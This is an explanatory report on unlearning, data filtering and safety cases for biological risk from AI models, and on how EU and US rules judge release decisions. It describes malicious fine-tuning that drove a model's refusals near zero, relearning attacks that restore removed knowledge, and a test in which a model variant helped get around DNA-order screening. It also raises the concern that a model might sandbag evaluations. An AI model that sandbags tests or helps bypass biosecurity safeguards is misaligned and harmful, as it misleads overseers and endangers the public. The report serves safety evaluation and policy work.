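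*Safety Cases* lists unlearning among its examples of control arguments rather than inability arguments. This fits the evidence from relearning tests. If a method only makes knowledge harder to reach, it works like a safeguard stored in the weights, and anyone with the weights can try to remove it. Unlearning would support an inability argument only if the model still failed tests of that knowledge after a serious attempt to retrain it.

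*Safety case template for frontier AI* reported that developers in 2024 relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. *Safety Cases* predicted that developers would move to control arguments as their systems became more powerful.

### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss is a detailed example of an inability argument. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets levels called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

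Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker could push gpt-oss past this level, using what they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards better attempts at a task. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero. They also trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser.

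OpenAI included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training material to make the model more capable, and did not use WMDP to test the result.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on five biology tests, using results from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
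| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model did well on knowledge tests but worse at troubleshooting failed experiments. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. The inability argument therefore depended mostly on weak practical skills and not on missing knowledge, since the model beat the experts on long questions about every stage of creating a biological threat.

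OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below High. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on the company's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average. This comparison is useful only if OpenAI was right about o3. One outside safety researcher thought there was about a 35% chance that o3 would in retrospect count as High, and about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would. He tentatively supported the release, but didn't think the tests could rule out that gpt-oss was High.

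In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises. It still scored below o3, and no model they tested could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Many failures came from managing time and tools poorly, which the researchers regard as general weaknesses. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

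The argument that a model is too weak in general to be dangerous stops working as models improve. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the two closed models it released in November 2026, 15 months after gpt-oss, meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

### Comparison with other open models

OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already download. While the company was testing the model, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than another rival, DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

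If anything, these comparisons overstate how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning. But a comparison with existing models doesn't show that any of them is safe. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level, and they recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

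A developer can use this second argument whether or not it has removed any knowledge. If no comparable open model exists, the developer has to rely on the first argument, and evidence of unlearning becomes much more valuable.

### Outside review

Before release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data on fixing laboratory protocols and wrote the test on unpublished protocols, which could not have been in the model's training data.

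A reviewer thought the test on published protocols covered real troubleshooting imperfectly and recommended that OpenAI drop it from the threshold. OpenAI declined, replying that removing the test would leave a major gap. Gpt-oss did worse than the median expert on this test, and that result was part of the evidence that the model was below High. If the test represents real laboratory problems badly, that evidence is weaker. WMDP's proxy questions raise the same validity issue.

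OpenAI's account gives the number of recommendations and describes how the company responded to them, but it doesn't show that the reviewers agreed with the final decision. A reviewer could find the methods reasonable and still think the results leave too much uncertainty.

### The untested part of the gpt-oss case

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the removed documents than by using reinforcement learning, as they did. Training on those documents would have been the closest equivalent to the relearning test that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own filtered models.

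The choice of reinforcement learning also matters because failure after it is weaker evidence of inability than failure after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct work. In reinforcement learning, a model that rarely succeeds on its own earns few rewards to learn from. *Safety Cases* considers supervised fine-tuning the best method for an inability argument. A model that still fails after it very probably lacks the ability. Wallace and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity, where it helped very little, but they don't report trying it in biology.

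The researchers do offer some indirect evidence. In biology, gpt-oss matched o4-mini even though OpenAI had cut several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. They suggest that attackers may therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. This is plausible for general biology, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the most hazardous documents, which the filter was meant to remove entirely. A few documents with rare details could help an attacker more than a large amount of ordinary text.

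Outside researchers can't settle this, because OpenAI has published so little about the filter. It has said that it reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and has disclosed roughly how much it reduced some biology datasets. A researcher who works on data filtering was glad that OpenAI had filtered at all, but complained that the company didn't state how much data it had removed, how much effort it had made, or how sophisticated the method was. He thought it could share far more without giving away trade secrets. The safety researcher who doubted the tests thought there was about a 40% chance that the filter had a large effect, although he would have expected a good filter to lower the virology scores.

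*Deep Ignorance* shows what a fuller account could include. O'Brien and colleagues reported the share of documents they removed, the filter's error rates, the extra computing it needed, and the scores of otherwise identical models trained without it. Other researchers can use these figures to try to explain a good or bad result. OpenAI's result could mean that filtering works badly on large models or that this filter was weak, and the two explanations would lead other developers to opposite decisions. Developers may have good reason to keep the list of filtered documents private, since an attacker could use it to learn what to look for, but the percentage of data removed would be almost no help to an attacker.

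### Biological models with viral data left out

Removing dangerous data plays a larger part in the release of biological sequence models. The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 left many viral sequences out of the training data and published the weights. Because anyone can run these models without outside safeguards, the omission protects people only to the extent that it makes the models less able to do harm, which is the reasoning behind an inability argument.

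*Safety Cases* sets the standard that such a model should still fail the relevant tasks after someone has trained it to do them. Evo 2 did not meet that standard, because outside researchers later restored some of the missing ability with a little training. A better reason to think Evo 2 posed little danger at the time is that it was poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations. But as with gpt-oss, this reason depends on the model being generally weak, which is little evidence about the next model.

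### Closed models above the threshold

OpenAI took a different approach with its closed models, planning safeguards that all leave the knowledge in the weights. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), the company said it expected its coming models to reach High capability in biology. It planned to train them to handle risky requests safely, monitor their use, have experts attack the safeguards, and secure its systems.

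In August 2025, the month it published gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models released in July 2026 as High in cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and makes the control argument that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

Reaching the High threshold would have defeated the argument for publishing the weights of gpt-oss, whereas for a closed model it means the developer needs stronger safeguards. The developer of a closed model can therefore overestimate what the model can do and still release it, while a developer who justifies release by the model's inability has an incentive to find that it falls short of the threshold.

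GPT-Rosalind-6 is OpenAI's model for biology and drug development. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model at the time, according to Infobae's news report *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only which requests the model answers and who can use it, limiting access to organizations it approves.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights but scored differently on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. The difference in refusals is large enough to explain the whole 15-point gap in accuracy, so the lower score is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra knows less.

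OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the company's 80% mark for High. With this adjustment, the model passed the mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification. The rule probably overstates what the model knows, since it may refuse some questions that it would have got wrong, but overstating is safer than understating when the result decides how strong the safeguards should be.

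The same rule would not work well for unlearning. In Doshi and Stickland's study, one unlearned model scored 3.0% on WMDP biology and answered only about 5% of the questions. Counting every missing answer as correct would raise its score to about 98%. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two, because unlearning might have suppressed the answers or damaged the model too much for it to give them. Evaluators can learn more by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

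### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released on November 17, 2026, SecureBio tested several variants of it with different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), some variants had the full set of safeguards that ordinary users would face. Others had the biological classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own training to make it refuse. Another, described as "railfree", had neither the classifiers nor the refusal training. SecureBio also tested a railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol for its earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

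OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the variant with classifiers switched off scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. It scored about the same on a newer version of the test with fewer shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of the result. Both scores exclude questions the model refused. On two other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio found no clear overall increase in biological ability.

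The most important result came from a test that asks an AI agent to get around the screening companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. With the classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this test, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio points out that a user could still apply that help to a dangerous sequence.

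SecureBio reported its first findings on October 30, four days after it received access. A week later, OpenAI supplied updated variants, and the one with classifiers switched off refused every request. In the variants with full safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request from the start. The original problem would therefore have mattered only if someone bypassed the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio considers both possible and wants the model itself to refuse as a second layer of protection.

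This is a good example of outside testing that changed a product before release. The testing changed the model's willingness to help, and the case for release remained a control argument. OpenAI classified the model as High in biology and chemistry and released it with safeguards. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the screening test, which gives some idea of the ability that would remain if every safeguard failed. Unlike better classifiers, effective unlearning could lower that score.

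thezvi raises another difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level in biology, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was in an evaluation than GPT-6 Astra had. He worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. There is no direct evidence in these scores that it did so. But the possibility is a bigger problem for an inability argument, because sandbagging would produce the low score that the argument needs. A control argument that already assumes the model is dangerous depends less on its score.

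OpenAI did not base any of the releases described here on a forgetting score. It based its decision to publish gpt-oss on the model's failures at practical tasks and on comparisons with other models, and its decisions to release the closed models on safeguards. Another developer may have used a forgetting score in a less public decision, but these cases set no precedent for treating one as sufficient.

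### The argument for classifiers over filtering

Anthropic investigated whether filtering could replace some of these safeguards. A researcher who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic has explained why the company decided against relying on filtering to address the risk of chemical and biological weapons. He accepts that filtering has one great advantage in principle, because if a model doesn't have the knowledge, it doesn't matter whether someone gets past its refusals or steals its weights.

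He writes that removing only information directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and that removing more had mixed results. He thinks Anthropic could have made progress with more research, but would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expects filtering to become less effective as models learn to look things up for themselves. Anthropic prefers classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them.

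Another participant in the discussion said that Anthropic had filtered some of Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for the company's stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but could not show conclusively that it was below that threshold. If this is right, Anthropic tried to make an inability argument, found the evidence too weak and relied on control instead.

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* replied that Anthropic's account omits the details needed to judge it. He asked how thorough the filter was, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with safe ones on related subjects. In his team's experience, adding general biology documents prevented most of the damage. He also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Anthropic's earlier paper had reported a 33% reduction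 on WMDP questions without significant harm to other abilities, and critics asked what had changed.

The two accounts may be compatible. The 33% reduction was only a few points of raw accuracy, and a filter could achieve that while doing little to stop a much larger model from helping with a real task. But without the later results, nobody outside the company can tell whether its filter failed, its models had become good enough to work out the missing information, or its standard had become stricter.

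Cost is a poor reason for a large developer not to find out. One participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, and noted that the cost rises in proportion to both numbers. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would therefore cost about $2 million, which is a lot for a university but manageable for a company that trains leading models.

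The argument about tools is harder to answer. A model with no hazardous knowledge could still search for it online, so a developer would need some way to stop the model from finding and using it. Someone who trusts classifiers to do this may see no further need to filter the training data. The open-book tests by O'Brien and colleagues support the claim that filtering is not enough on its own, since their filtered models made good use of documents in the prompt. But filtering is unnecessary only if the classifiers are reliable. If they sometimes fail, a model that first has to find the information is still safer than one that can provide it immediately, though how much safer depends on how easily it can search.

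The *Deep Ignorance* co-author suggested a compromise for closed models. A company could train one model on filtered data for nearly all its users, then train a copy on the missing material for registered scientists. GPT-Rosalind-6 serves similar customers but shares its weights with the general model. If the weights were separate, someone who broke through the general model's safeguards would gain less. The plan works because a filtered model can learn the missing subject fairly easily, which is also the main objection to relying on filtering for models with public weights.

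Anthropic's argument is about models that stay on a company's servers. The Anthropic researcher also limits it to chemical and biological weapons, and thinks the balance could be different for other subjects. A developer of an open-weight model can't rely on classifiers instead of filtering, because users can run the model without them. If filtering and unlearning both fail, the developer has to keep the weights private unless it can show that the model is too weak to be dangerous or that equally dangerous models are already available.

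## What regulators ask developers to show

The companies in the previous section mostly judged their models against thresholds they wrote themselves. In the European Union, the developer of a highly capable model must also by law assess and reduce its risks, whether or not it publishes the weights. Some US states require developers to publish safety policies, but US federal guidance and the British government's testing are voluntary. None of these sets a passing score on WMDP, so a developer who wants to rely on a forgetting score has to show how that score helps meet much broader requirements.

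### The legal duty in the European Union

The main duties are in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a legal term for dangers that come with the most capable models and could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. Companies that put such models on the market must evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and run and document adversarial tests. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not specify a benchmark or a method for making a model safer.

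According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though this threshold is under review. Most models in unlearning research fall far below it. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens, or 2.3 × 10²² operations, which is less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Even gpt-oss-120b may fall below it. An H100 processor can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the 2.1 million processor-hours OpenAI used come to at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is only a rough check, because lower precision would allow more operations in the same time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

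Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from these duties. Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the models pose systemic risk.

A company that meets a European harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the Article 55 duties the standard covers. Until the EU publishes one, companies can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. A company that does neither has to convince the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance.

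### Requirements in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the general duties into ten commitments. The independent experts who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. Signing it commits a company to specific steps but does not prove that the company complies with the law.

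Every signatory must consider the risk that its model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The Code describes this risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Signatories therefore need to assess uplift, the fifth claim in the case for release, and test scores matter only as evidence about what people could do with the model.

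The Code accepts many kinds of evidence, including question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, trials with people, and proxy tests for classified material. It also requires some open-ended testing, since a fixed set of questions can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to ask about. All evaluations need three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate within the test itself. Signatories can show this by, for example, using a large enough sample, keeping test data out of training, and "controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation".
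- **External validity:** the result is a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A model can get some WMDP questions right by picking the longest answer. This is a clear example of a spurious correlation, so a developer who reports only plain accuracy would have trouble showing that the evaluation has internal validity.

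The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Signatories must use techniques that minimize the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and the Code gives fine-tuning as an example. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they are assessing. They must also test the model with the tools it is likely to have in use. For an open-weight model, evaluators can't match misuse actors without retraining it.

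The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the company plans to release the model. Its examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, although the data it describes could teach a model bad habits, not hazardous knowledge. The Code doesn't mention unlearning by name, but its list of examples is open-ended, and its preamble encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, as unlearning aims to do.

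When a release depends on a particular safeguard, signatories have to test how well it works, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective later. Relearning tests provide evidence on whether the safeguard has been got around. Its future effectiveness is harder to judge, and earlier defenses have not held up well.

In addition to running their own tests, signatories must bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. These evaluators should get whatever access the risk calls for, which can include the model's activations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. One of its two exceptions to outside testing is for a company that searched early and found nobody suitable. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

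A signatory can use the other exception if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model qualifies if its scores on relevant light benchmarks are no higher, it creates no materially different risk scenario, and nothing else about it suggests a material increase in risk. Unlearning lowers scores, but the Code's elicitation rules also apply to these benchmarks, so the scores must be measured after a serious attempt to bring the knowledge out. If the older model is closed, publishing the new one's weights creates a new risk scenario, because strangers can retrain it.

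### Timing and enforcement

The Code's signatories may release a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as under-elicitation. They must justify this decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Code doesn't require them to wait for the AI Office's approval.

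The full report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days later, provided the company sends an interim version with its main justification. The delay matters little for a closed model, but the AI Office could end up reviewing an open-weight model after its release can no longer be reversed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or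 €15 million. The fixed sum is larger for companies with turnover below €500 million, which probably include many smaller developers of open-weight models.

The AI Office began using these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and that some of them concerned security, monitoring and independent evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

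The European Commission is still building the capacity to test models. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was setting up secure environments for testing the most advanced ones. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it is part of a consortium developing tests for biological threats for the AI Office. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models before release, which shows how few organizations have the necessary expertise. Its two roles could become awkward if the Commission has to judge a report that relies on SecureBio's results.

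The standard for independent testing is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Topics include which evaluators are qualified, what access they need, and when a company may delay or redact their findings.

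### How much companies can decide for themselves

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, concludes that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. It identifies three resulting problems. Evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Most evaluations cover the standard public version of a model, so other arrangements, such as special access for approved customers, get less consistent attention. And the AI Office knows little about how companies respond to new findings about biological risk, before or after release.

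Forgetting scores illustrate the first problem. Suppose two companies' models each answer 50% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. If one company assumes that random guessing would get 25%, it will report knowledge of a third of the answers. If the other uses the 46% expected from always choosing the longest option, it will report 7%. The Code doesn't tell them which baseline to use.

GovAI makes nine recommendations, some of which depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The priorities include reporting uplift in a standard format, publishing how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and deciding in advance how a company will respond when a model crosses each capability threshold. Deciding in advance would be particularly useful for open-weight models, since most of the possible responses, such as restricting access, have to come before release.

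*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including what the tests cover, how evaluators ran them, and how the results affected decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies this standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, but each included useful details the others left out.

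Standard reporting won't determine how strong a safeguard has to be. Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. Unlearning evaluations lack an agreed attack budget. The Code requires robustness against fine-tuning but doesn't specify how many steps, how much data or what learning rates to try, and the same defense could pass or fail depending on those choices.

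### The United States and Britain

No US federal law requires developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance for companies. The second draft of its guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, dates from January 2025. NIST wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop a model, but acknowledged that others in the supply chain also have a role.

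NIST's draft takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from a 2023 executive order. The definition covers models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, and models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. The second criterion addresses the main weakness of forgetting scores, because an unlearned model that regains its knowledge after a few dozen training steps would still count as dual-use, however badly it did on the original test. But President Trump revoked the order in the same month that NIST published the draft, so the definition no longer has the order's authority.

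In January 2026, NIST published separate draft guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. This guidance is more relevant to the problems with WMDP than anything in AI 800-1, although a well-run benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Like AI 800-1, it is voluntary.

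Binding rules in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law lets developers choose the tests.

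SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would have difficulty relying on that exception if it announced that its model had lost all dangerous biological knowledge when internal results had already shown the knowledge returning after brief retraining.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Whether audits make a real difference will depend largely on their scope. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own framework might approve a release that relied on a single forgetting score, if the framework allowed it.

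In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes research on them, including some of the work on filtered protein models. It is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't stop a release or order a company to repeat a test.

### Controlling access to pathogen data

A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 would instead control access to some data on pathogens. Such rules would apply to whoever holds the data, so they could limit what any developer's model learns without the developer having to filter training data or make the model unlearn anything.

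Controls on data could also make filtering more durable, since getting good data may be an attacker's main obstacle to retraining a filtered model. They can't recall protein sequences already public, so they would help most with data that scientists have not yet produced or published. For example, new measurements of how mutations affect a virus could be more useful to an attacker than another sequence.

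Restrictions on the data would burden vaccine researchers and others who need it, and someone would have to decide who gets access. They would also do little about general scientific knowledge or models already trained on the data. But they could limit what attackers use to retrain a published model, which a developer can't control even if it filters its own training data perfectly.

### How the two standards differ

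Researchers use forgetting scores mainly to compare methods, while regulators want to know whether a particular release is acceptable. The table compares a typical WMDP result with what the Code requires.

| | Forgetting score in a typical research paper | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the claim | Accuracy on four-choice questions | Whether the risks from a model are acceptable |
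| Assumed attacker | Often someone who can't change the weights | The attackers in the company's own risk scenarios |
| Elicitation effort | One fixed prompt | At least what those attackers could manage |
| Threshold | Close to 25% | Measurable risk tiers that the company sets and justifies |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Often a single number | Statistical evidence and a safety margin |
| Independence of the tester | Usually the people who developed the method | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
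| Validity after release | Not part of the test | Monitoring, and a new report if the justification weakens |
| Burden of proof | On critics, who have to find the flaw | On the company, which has to justify the release |

The burden of proof probably matters most. A paper that reports a score of 27% after unlearning is useful even if another team later restores the knowledge, because the field learns from the failure. But if a company relies on the same result to release a model's weights, they will already be public when another team restores the knowledge.

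The right-hand column is also less strict than it looks, because the company sets the tiers and writes the scenarios that determine which attackers count. If it leaves a capable attacker out of its scenarios, the required elicitation becomes less demanding too.

### A model that scores 27%

Suppose a company trains a language model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the model above the EU's threshold and below California's. The model answers 80% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning and 27% afterwards, with almost no change on MMLU. The company has signed the Code and wants to publish the weights. Its main evidence on biological risk is the 27% score.

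Some of the Code's questions have good answers. Anyone with the model can repeat the test, because the questions and the scoring program are public. The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise score, with a 95% interval from 24.6% to 29.4%. The score is compatible with guessing, and after correcting for guessing, the upper end of the interval would mean that the model knows the answers to about 6% of the questions, or 75 of them. The fall from 80% also shows that unlearning has a large effect when someone asks the questions in the standard way, which is part of what the Code means by a safeguard working as planned.

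Internal validity is more doubtful. The score is well below the 39.9% scored by the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, so it could reflect damage to the new model's processing as well as lost knowledge. The company could check this with little extra work by using cloze scoring and a test that shows the model only the answer options.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With the usual letter scoring, these would be five questions and five letters, from which the AI Office could learn almost nothing. Written answers would be much more informative. If the model wrote gibberish in 20% of its answers, five samples would include at least one such answer 67% of the time. If it did so in 5%, they would include one only 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so here.

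The score doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge elicitation could recover, because the company used one prompt and never tried to retrain the model. Suppose outside evaluators train it on a few harmless texts and its accuracy rises to 70%. The Code requires the report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. The company would have to present both numbers, and the second shows what an attacker could get. The unlearning would then fail the robustness requirement for an open-weight release, although it might still be useful as one safeguard on a closed model.

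If the evaluators tried many training settings and the score stayed near 27%, the company would have a much better case, but an incomplete one. The biology questions don't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they only partly cover the release of pandemic agents, a stage that the Code includes. They also don't show whether the model could use a scientific paper that someone pastes into the prompt. The company would need other tests for these, and some evidence about uplift, perhaps from a digital trial with novices.

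Finally, the company has to describe what would invalidate its justification, such as a new retraining method that restores the knowledge. If such a method appeared, the company would have to update its report, and under the Code it might have to withdraw the model. Because a company can't recall other people's copies of an open-weight model, a careful one would want a larger safety margin for it than for a closed model with the same score. The Code's requirement to consider the release strategy supports this.

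### Flexible standards or fixed metrics

A regulator might never see the problems with this filing. The company could argue that its scenarios involve only novices who can't retrain a model, and that a score of 27% on WMDP is well below the 35% where its tier for dangerous biological knowledge begins. A good reviewer would reject this argument, because novices can download models that other people have retrained. But words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" are vague enough for the company to defend its position, and the weights may be public by the time the AI Office objects.

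According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter from three organizations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament argues that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results. More precise requirements would make this easier, because an inspector can check whether a company ran a specified test more easily than whether its testing was appropriate.

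The argument against fixed metrics is that companies would aim for the metric, and that the metric might be wrong. Suppose the EU had adopted a limit of 35% on WMDP biology in 2024, when the benchmark was new and 25% seemed the obvious score for an ignorant model. The limit would have favored the weaker of two safeguards. Zephyr would have passed after RMU with 31.2%, although training on five unrelated texts could restore nearly all its accuracy, while the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, whose accuracy did not recover after training on Wikipedia text, would have failed with 39.9%. Developers could also have cheated easily, because a model that always picks the same letter scores about 25%.

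Fixed numbers in law can also go out of date quickly. The 10²⁵ threshold is under review after barely a year in force, and it only determines which models the strictest rules cover. A passing score on a public benchmark would probably go out of date faster, because developers train on the questions and researchers find new shortcuts.

Regulators could make a vague standard more specific by requiring particular tests, without setting a single passing score. For unlearning, the AI Office could ask every company to report results in several formats, with and without the questions, and after retraining across a stated range of budgets. A company could still argue that its result is good enough, but it could no longer omit the test most likely to contradict that claim.

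Companies might then design defenses that survive only the listed attacks. The AI Office could reduce this risk by choosing some settings itself, keeping them private, and using questions that developers have never seen. The biological tests it has commissioned could serve this purpose. But outside researchers can't check private tests for faults like the ones they found in WMDP.

More testing also costs more, especially for small developers. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarizes a *Science* study by the AI Office and the Commission's research service, which examines how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. A relearning test should do well by that standard. Retraining a large model may cost far more than retraining the small ones in research papers, but a basic version of the test would still cost very little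 compared with the model's original training.
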